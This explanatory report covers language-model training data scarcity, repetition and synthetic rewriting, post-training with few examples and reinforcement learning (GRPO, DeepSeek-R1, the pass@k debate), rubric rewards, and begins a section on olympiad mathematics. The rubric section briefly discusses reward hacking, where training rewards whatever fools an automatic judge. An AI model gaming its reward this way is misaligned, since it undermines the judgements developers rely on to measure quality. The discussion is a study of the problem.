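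Even 40 trillion tokens is less than half of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text. The unused share may be larger still, because training totals can include repeated and model-written text. Disclosed totals have also grown more slowly than Epoch projected. Its trend implied nearly 60 trillion tokens by 2026, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion. Either the companies that publish no figures are training on more text, or developers have found better uses for their money than adding more web pages.

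*Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the model's training text came from collections that NVIDIA gives away, so a newcomer can download most of what it needs. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) records that SK Telecom planned about 8 trillion tokens for the first stage of training and stopped after 6.4 trillion, so a lack of text wasn't what limited that model.

### Reading the same text again

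The rule about four passes comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and varied how often each one saw the same text. To describe the results they replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

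U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant R\* sets how fast repetition loses its value, and its estimate from the experiments is about 15.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and makes four passes over them. Then R is 3, the bracket is 1 − e^(−0.2) = 0.181, and D′ is 10 + 10 × 15 × 0.181 = 37 trillion. The developer processes 40 trillion tokens and gets the same benefit as from 37 trillion fresh ones. With 40 passes, R is 39, the bracket is 0.926, and D′ is 149 trillion, but the developer processes 400 trillion tokens. D′ can never exceed 160 trillion, however many passes the developer makes.

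The result for four passes has direct support. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. The result for 40 passes lacks such support. Some of the heavily repeated runs, including runs of 44 passes, got worse partway through training, and Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula badly underestimates the final loss of such runs. The formula is built so that repetition can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it.

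A model that has seen a page often enough overfits. It begins to memorise the page's exact wording, which makes it worse at predicting pages it hasn't seen. To account for this, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated tokens at full value in the Chinchilla formula and adds a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of repeats (R) and the size of the model (N), and shrinks as the amount of different text (U) grows. Its simplest version is P · R · N/U, where P is a fitted constant.

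They then tested the competing formulas by letting each one plan a training run. With 500 million different tokens, the resulting perplexities were as follows (lower is better):

| Formula that planned the run | Perplexity, 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity, 2 × 10¹⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 18.95 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 18.65 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 18.48 | 17.73 |

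Doubling the computation made the models worse under both older formulas. For the larger budget, the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, while Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. A developer short of text should apparently spend extra computation on a bigger model well before reaching the 16 passes that Muennighoff and colleagues still found worthwhile.

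Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly by finding, for each training run that repeated text, how much fresh text would have given a model of the same size the same loss. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Over four passes of a billion-token corpus, the average repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one to a model with 59 million parameters, but 0.59 to a model with one billion parameters. The 2023 formula gives 0.91 for both. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended worse than a single pass over the same text.

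They also found that repetition does less harm when a model is trained on more tokens per parameter (D/N). Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, which is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300.

It is unclear how to apply the formula to frontier models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token. The formula allows between five and six passes if all the parameters count, and about 13 if only the active ones do. But Eric Tramel, a researcher at NVIDIA, reports in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026) that in practice mixture-of-experts models tolerate repetition worse than others, and that their performance suffers after about two passes. Tramel gives no measurements, but practitioners'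 experience is probably the better guide here, because Chai and Xiong fitted the formula to models with at most 361 million parameters, none of them mixture-of-experts models.

### Getting more from each pass

If memorisation makes repeated text less useful, developers can try to prevent it. They usually use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that only patterns the text keeps reinforcing last. Most developers set its strength to 0.1, a habit from when models were trained on each page only once.

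Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well models could do if text were scarce and computation unlimited. They trained on only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, loss rose after too many passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes separately for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value. With these settings, bigger models were always better, even at 140 times the size the Chinchilla ratio recommends for that much text. The curve fitted to these results levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

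Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, varying only their random starting values and the order of the pages, and averaged their scores for each possible next token. Together, three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues attribute this to each model happening to learn different features of the text. If both the size and the number of models grew without limit, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the predicted loss. A single 300-million-parameter model that learned from an ensemble of eight kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

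A fivefold gain would help more than adding all the text on social media, but Kim and colleagues extrapolated it from small runs to the limit of infinite computation. Applying the settings of their largest model to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would require about 105 trillion parameters and eight passes over the text, or roughly 8 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI did not expect a training run of even 5 × 10²⁸ operations before 2028. A developer could get part of the gain with much less computation, and using extra computation to learn more from the same text will become more attractive as computation gets cheaper relative to text.

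Later work supports the central finding about weight decay and adds smaller gains. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also hid random tokens from the model during part of its training, which makes exact wording harder to memorise. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked words, had seemed much better suited to scarce text than ordinary models mostly because the ordinary models had been trained with poor settings. In one comparison, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42.

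Studies differ on whether a fixed amount of text limits how much a model can learn. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula in which every corpus has a best model size, beyond which loss rises even with unlimited computation. Kim and colleagues saw no such turning point once they had tuned their settings. The two results are compatible, because Bryant and Liu fit their formula to one training method at a time, whereas Kim and colleagues changed the method as the model grew. The turning point therefore depends partly on the training method, so a curve from a single method can't show how much more a model could learn from a text.

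Bryant and Liu's more practical contribution is to include the price of data in their formula. When fresh text is free, the formula gives the Chinchilla balance. As text gets more expensive, the optimum shifts towards buying less and repeating it more often. A developer might therefore start repeating text long before it runs out, because licences cost more than chips.

### Having a model rewrite the text

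Instead of repeating a web page, a developer can have a language model rewrite it, with an instruction such as "turn this into a list of questions and answers", and train on both versions. In Tramel's example, a sentence stating that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power, is reworded. The paraphrase adds no facts, but it can help the model being trained distinguish the facts from the wording.

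Tramel's lecture collects measurements of the gains from rewriting text. In one comparison, models trained on BeyondWeb, a largely rewritten corpus, needed 23.2 billion tokens to reach the accuracy that took 180 billion with RedPajama, an older web collection. Even counting the rewriting, this took 14 per cent of the computation. RedPajama is a weak baseline, however, and some of the gain may come from better source pages. A study of more than a thousand models by Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) found that rewritten text alone did no better than ordinary web pages. The best results came from mixing about one part rewrites with two parts web text, which sped up learning five- to tenfold. Tramel works on synthetic data for a company that sells the chips for generating it, but his lecture includes the results that limit the method.

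Rewriting is also the only way of getting more training data from the same text that developers already use at full scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. By Tramel's figures, generating the synthetic tokens took about 15 per cent of the computation needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole collection. Small models rewrite text well, since rewording a page is much easier than recalling its contents from memory.

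Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted a formula to study whether a model can surpass the one that rewrote its training text. They started from the Chinchilla formula, let the floor E vary with the share of rewrites, and added a penalty for repeating the human text. Unlike earlier studies, they counted the computation used for rewriting as part of the training budget. The best share of rewrites rose with the budget, from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32 per cent at 10²².

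To check the forecast, they trained a model with 22 billion parameters at the larger budget. Its loss was within 1.1 per cent of the prediction. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of web text better than the model that had done the rewriting, with about a tenth of that model's training computation. The detailed scores, in bits per byte (lower is better), show where the benefit came from:

| Test text | Human text only | 32% rewrites | The rewriting model |
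|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Academic papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Program code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |

For Wikipedia and academic papers the gain is about 1 per cent, and for general web pages there is none. The gain is large for code because the human text in this experiment contained little of it, while the rewriting model had been trained on a lot. Rewriting therefore passed knowledge from one model to another. That is useful to a small developer, but it can't help the developer of the world's strongest model, who has no better model to learn from.

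Roberts and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to that developer's position. They trained a model on a single pass through 5 billion tokens of human text, then had it rewrite that text to train a new model of the same size. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites from a stronger model. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, mixing original and rewritten text worked better than repeating the original. Repetition alone made the models worse beyond three passes. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 per cent on the smallest training budget to 71 per cent on the largest. On question answering, though, repetition alone was slightly better up to a training budget of six passes.

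This is the best evidence so far that a developer can extract more from a fixed text without a better teacher. It also partly contradicts a forecast by Qin and colleagues (2026) that paraphrasing would stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. The contradiction is only partial because the 22-billion-parameter model had plenty of fresh text and a well-trained outside rewriter, and no model above 3 billion parameters had to rely on its own rewrites. The gains were also smaller when Roberts and colleagues started from a different web collection, so rewriting may help less when the source text is already good.

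### Does training on model-written text ruin models?

The standard objection is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024 how rare content disappears and output becomes more uniform when each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output.

Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and that a model which has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the successor, trained only on those documents, cannot learn about it. Common topics are safe, but rare ones can drop out in each generation, and later models trained only on their predecessors' output cannot recover them.

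Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argue in reply that the damage depends on discarding the human text. They found that models didn't collapse when each generation kept the original documents and added model-written ones, which keeps the information in the human text available for training. Tramel makes the same point about industry practice, where developers mix rewrites with the original pages. A rewrite also stays much closer to the original content than text a model writes from scratch, because it starts from a human document. Kang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Rewritten pages caused no degradation, but textbook-style material that a model composed itself did harm when it made up a large share of the training text.

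The reply is convincing for text that a developer generates and labels, but less so for the web, where model-written pages are unlabeled. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Only a fraction of that text ends up on public pages, but crawlers can't reliably identify it. Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem by using only pages from before 2023. A company that wants its model to know about later events can't do that, so the stock of text that is certain to be human has more or less stopped growing.

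### Has anyone run out yet?

There is no public sign that English web text is running out. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini project, wrote "No walls in sight!" after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025. He was promoting his own product and talking about pretraining as a whole, but the disclosed training sets support the same conclusion, as does OpenAI's falling loss in 2026, at least for code. Developers do seem to lack more text of the quality they want, which would explain why they pay for rewriting while tens of trillions of tokens of mediocre web pages remain unused.

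Text has been scarce for years in some languages and specialised fields. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a standard web collection, after filtering, contains on the order of 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, enough to train a model of about 7 million parameters in a single pass. Models perform better in these languages than so little text would allow because they carry over much of what they learn from English. Lovelace and colleagues count mathematics and code among the fields where developers have far more computation than specialised text. OpenAI's use of synthetic data for domains and languages with little text suggests that it has met the same shortage.

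We can still only extrapolate whether the remedies would work for a frontier model that had used up the web. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, while DeepSeek used about 165,000 times as many. A large crawl also contains many near-copies that filters miss, so a model trained on it for one pass has already seen its popular passages many times, and further passes may help less than they did in a small, clean experiment. Companies have a much stronger incentive than university groups to find out, but they rarely publish what they learn about data.

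## What does post-training add, and how much of it still depends on people?

Post-training can take a language model from solving one in six problems of a school mathematics contest to solving nearly four in five. Developers no longer have to show the model how people solve such problems, but they still need problems and answers from people. Researchers disagree about whether the model gains new abilities this way or only uses its old ones more reliably. Training a model to write well is harder, because no program can check whether an essay is good.

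### A thousand examples

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues made a capable assistant by fine-tuning a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it the form its answers should take. But *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a later finding that while a model picks up format and style from as few as 100 examples, its reasoning keeps improving with more. In early 2025, two groups tested how much a thousand examples could improve a model's performance in contest mathematics.

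Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each one. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two existing models could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Alibaba's downloadable Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. When they also appended the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, it often rechecked its work, and the score reached 56.7 per cent without further training. Only about 54 per cent of the training solutions were correct, according to the model that graded them, so the examples seem to have taught the model how to work through problems more than they taught it mathematics.

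Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started from the same model and chose 817 problems from tens of millions. They read candidate solutions, some written by experts and some by models, and kept those that explained the difficult steps fully and included frequent checks of their results.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as tested for s1 | none | 26.7% | 84.0% |
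| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| Same method, all questions | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as tested for LIMO | none | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen model | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% |

Both groups concluded that the model could already reason and that a few examples activated the ability. The best evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who also gave their 817 examples to Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size whose pretraining had included less mathematics, and of lower quality. It reached only 10.0 per cent on the AIME. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) also supports this conclusion. After the same fine-tuning, a model without extra reasoning data in its pretraining averaged 42.8 per cent on mathematics tests, while the best model with such data averaged 64.7 per cent.

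The effect of a few examples clearly depends on what the model learned before, but not all of that came from pretraining. Alibaba had already fine-tuned its Instruct model and trained it with reinforcement learning before either group used it. Many of the example solutions also came from Gemini or from DeepSeek-R1, which had undergone far more extensive training. A thousand examples were therefore enough to pass a skill from one model to another that was nearly ready for it, but they might not have been enough to create the skill.

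### What critics found

The AIME scores are less precise than they look. A year's contest has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The two groups got scores ten points apart for the same starting model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small contests varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. Gains of 23 and 41 points are too large to attribute to chance, but the evidence for selecting training questions carefully is weaker. In the s1 experiments, a model trained on 1,000 random questions scored 36.7 per cent, solving four fewer problems than the model trained on selected questions.

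Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* that carefully built training sets did only about one point better than random ones. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on random samples of DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions and tested it on AIME problems sorted by difficulty. With at least 500 long solutions, from any branch of mathematics, accuracy on medium problems rose from about 10 to about 90 per cent. On hard problems, the small sets gave about 25 per cent accuracy, which rose slowly with more data before levelling off near 65 per cent. Two models got past that level, one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other using a program to do its calculations. All the models struggled with the hardest problems, which needed an unusual idea.

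Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the hard problems to their length. They split one geometry problem into four steps and gave each to LIMO separately. It solved them 100, 87.5, 87.5 and 25 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, LIMO should solve the whole problem 19 per cent of the time, but it did so only 12.5 per cent of the time.

Some of the problems may also have been in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller Qwen2.5 model the first 60 per cent of each problem. It completed more than half of the MATH500 problems and six of the 30 from the 2024 AIME word for word, but none from the 2025 AIME. They did not test the larger model that s1 and LIMO used, but Alibaba probably trained it on similar text. However, memory can't explain everything, because LIMO also raised the score from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent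 on problems from a 2024 Chinese school competition, which Ye and colleagues added to limit contamination.

A model that scores well can still have other weaknesses. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested how well models recover from a misleading line of reasoning that someone else has begun, and LIMO did worst. Smaller models trained on few examples were not always bad at this, but their results varied greatly from one training checkpoint to the next.

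### Learning from four attempts

Fine-tuning on another model's solutions is little help to a developer who already has the strongest model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems and a way to check the answers, not worked solutions. One widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

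Consider a problem that Wu and colleagues take from MATH500: for how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power? The number *n* must divide 24, which has eight divisors, and leaving out 1 gives seven. Suppose the model writes four solutions, and two of them forget to leave out 1. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

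| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes every token of the second solution more probable and every token of the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The algorithm caps each change so that one unusually lucky group can't shift the model too far. With a typical cap of 20 per cent, raising a token's probability from 0.10 earns no further reward beyond 0.12 in one update. Many versions also penalise the model for moving far from where it started.

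An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computation. The feedback is still crude. If the second solution had reached 7 through two errors that cancelled out, training would have made both more likely.

If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all four attempts in 96 groups out of 100. With 16 attempts per group, it will fail them all in 85 out of 100. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve sometimes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes starting with problems within reach and moving on to harder ones as the model improves.

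### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how far this method could go. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The team prompted it to reason before answering, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to that format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when the team took the most common answer from many attempts. Its solutions also grew longer, and it more often stopped to check a step or try another approach.

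R1-Zero's answers were unpleasant to read and mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 the team put human guidance back in. They fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. After that, they fine-tuned it again on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them from tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, using models trained to judge these qualities. These additions made the model more pleasant and more versatile, but hardly better at contest problems. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the mathematics test, according to Nature Asia, less than two points above R1-Zero.

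The result is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason through long problems without human demonstrations in post-training. It doesn't show that the model could have done so without any human solutions, because pretraining had included a great many. The claim that no stronger model helped also needs qualifying, because the team acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that peer reviewers' comments led the team to clarify what data it had used.

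The 2024 AIME problems were public before R1's release, but the 2025 contest took place a few weeks after it. DeepSeek later reported that R1 scored 70 per cent on the 2025 contest, somewhat below its score on the 2024 problems but still far above the base model's score on them.

### New abilities or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning had not taught models to solve anything new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose one model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves about 5 per cent and the second solves 60 per cent. More attempts don't raise the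 second model's score, but the first model overtakes it at the 18th attempt and reaches 96 per cent by the 64th, because its chance of failing a problem 64 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁴, or under 4 per cent.

Real models showed a milder form of the same pattern. Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that others had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions were better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly every AIME problem that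 their trained versions could. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts.

A model given many attempts may also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues dealt with this by reading solutions to the hardest problems. Of six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved and that they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. Memorised problems could still have helped the Qwen base models on the older mathematics tests, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given the programming results and those for Meta's Llama, which showed much less sign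 of memorisation.

How much the result matters depends on whether something can pick out the correct attempt. If nothing can, one correct answer among 64 is of little use. For formal proofs and for code with good tests, a program can find the correct attempt, so losing rare solutions matters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this case and suggests that training should treat keeping rare solutions, making known ones reliable and finding new ones as separate jobs. It argues that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes known solutions reliable.

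### Replies to the pass@k result

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon, so they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. The gains at large *k* were greatest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already good, coverage shrank, as Yue and colleagues had also found. The starting model was small and had learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what the same training would do to a large base model.

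Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test with randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. With correct rewards, a Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy rose above what it had reached with 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards did not reliably improve the model, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. On MATH500, by contrast, even random rewards improved the Qwen model's score, but not a Llama model's. Results that rest only on Qwen and old mathematics tests are therefore suspect, whichever side they support.

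Some 2026 papers examine individual problems instead of totals. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) singled out problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total can therefore fall even when the model solves new problems. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

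*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides' results. Suppose that a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step's reliability to 95 per cent, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. It can then solve a problem that was in practice out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

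Researchers who examine models' internal workings also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changed the answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features associated with reasoning and identified 13 that were near zero early in training and clearly present at the end. It also found that training had strengthened many features already in the base model. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns arithmetic errors and the other a small number of new features among many old ones.

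Part of the dispute is over what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense reinforcement learning can never produce a solution that the base model could not. But nobody can make 70,000 attempts at every problem. The evidence of 2026 supports the modest claim that, within a realistic number of attempts, reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, mostly by making familiar steps reliable, but often leaves it unable to solve a few that it could. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

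### How far more reinforcement learning helps

Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that accuracy on problems held out of training follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the accuracy at the start, and A is the level at which the curve flattens. M is the computation that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 0.20 for R₀, 0.60 for A and 1 for B, the model reaches an accuracy of 0.40 when C = M, 0.52 when C = 4M and 0.58 when C = 16M.

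Their recommended recipe, called ScaleRL, stayed close to the curve predicted from its early results in a run of 100,000 hours. Some design choices changed A itself, while many others only changed how fast a model approached it, so a method that looks better after a short run can level off lower. A much larger model had a higher A and passed the smaller one's final level with about a sixth of the computation.

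A applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, so it is not a ceiling on reinforcement learning in general. Any such curve also has to flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. But the effect of model size fits what the LIMO experiment found with Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5. A better pretrained model gets more out of the same later training, so pretraining and post-training are not really alternatives.

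### When no program can check the answer

All these experiments rely on answers that a program can mark. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts such answers with people's preferences, which are subjective and therefore an imperfect basis for rewards. Having experts mark every attempt would also take too long. Sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 writing tasks would produce 160,000 essays, and at an hour each, marking them would take one person 80 years of full-time work.

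Developers therefore turn to rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues showed on medical and scientific tasks that a rubric can replace the answer key in reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual scoring formula. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault. A model judges whether each criterion applies to the answer. The score is the sum of the weights for the strengths the answer has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total of all weights.

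Suppose that a rubric for a literature review gives 5 points for describing the main opposing finding fairly, 3 for citing at least ten relevant papers, and 4 for having no invented sources. A review that describes the opposing finding fairly but cites eight papers, one of them invented, earns 5/12, or 0.42. A review that ignores the opposing finding but cites ten real, relevant papers earns 7/12, or 0.58. Training on this rubric would push the model towards writing reviews like the second. Whether the second review is better is an academic judgement, which the person who set the points has already made.

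*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check any criterion that can be tested against a known value. In the example, the program would check the citations but not the fairness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, adds that a piece of writing often has to meet several requirements at once, which a single right-or-wrong verdict can't capture.

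Researchers have tried several ways around this. Some train a judge to compare two texts, which is easier than scoring one text alone. *Writer-R1* (2026) instead draws up a different rubric for each writing task, shows it to the model before it writes, and then uses the same rubric to score the result. This makes the requirements clear, but the model practises with a rubric that someone asking for an essay usually can't supply.

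The deeper problem is that training also rewards the judge's mistakes, as it does with human raters. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's essays are good, and the judge approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the others. Only about 15 per cent of the essays it approves are good. In the other 85 per cent, training strengthens whatever misled the judge. By contrast, if a model solves 1 per cent of a set of AIME problems and guesses on the rest, about 91 per cent of the answers marked correct come from real solutions. Both rewards are stand-ins for quality, but a model is much less likely to earn the mathematical one by accident.

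*Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts for such training, with a fifth reserved for validation. Experts had curated an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, or about 3,000 in all. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. In a separate test, the model also improved on most types of instruction, especially those about punctuation. The improvement is real but much smaller than R1-Zero's fivefold gain on the AIME, and following instructions is one of the easier parts of writing to judge.

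### Where people still come in

Post-training uses fewer human answers than it did in 2023, but people still take part at every stage:

| Part of post-training | What people do | What models and programs do |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Write problems and supply reliable answers or tests | Vary problems, filter them by difficulty and mark attempts |
| Demonstrations | Show how to do specialised work, and edit examples | Write most of the reasoning and discard wrong solutions |
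| Preferences | Compare answers and set rules for good behaviour | Predict those choices for millions of other answers |
| Rubrics | Decide what matters in a field and how much | Draft criteria and apply them to each answer |
| Quality control | Check whether the automatic judge agrees with experts | Flag cases for review |

Collecting more demonstrations is not always worth the expense. When *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) used 1,000 worked rationales instead of 10,000 before reinforcement learning, the final score fell by only 1.2 points. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that a small, carefully chosen set often brings out a model's reasoning. These results favour paying a few people with rare skills over paying many people for routine answers.

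The market has moved in that direction. Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals to train AI models, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. The company's own figures imply roughly 17,000 hours of expert work a day at this one supplier. Some of that work goes into problems with definite answers. In fields such as history or law, experts have to spend much more of their time describing what a good answer looks like and checking that the automatic judge hasn't started to reward something else.

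## How good have models become at olympiad mathematics?

The strongest models can now solve every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students. In 2024, Google's best system solved four of the six problems, with help from human translators and up to three days of computation. In 2026, two Chinese companies reported full marks from the contest's own graders, and other groups reported the same score for models that anyone can pay to use. These results differ in who graded the proofs and how many attempts the model had, and a score means little unless the reader knows both.

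### The contest and its scoring

Each country sends up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each solution is a written proof worth up to seven points, so the maximum score is 42. The problems usually get harder over each day, so few students solve problems 3 and 6.

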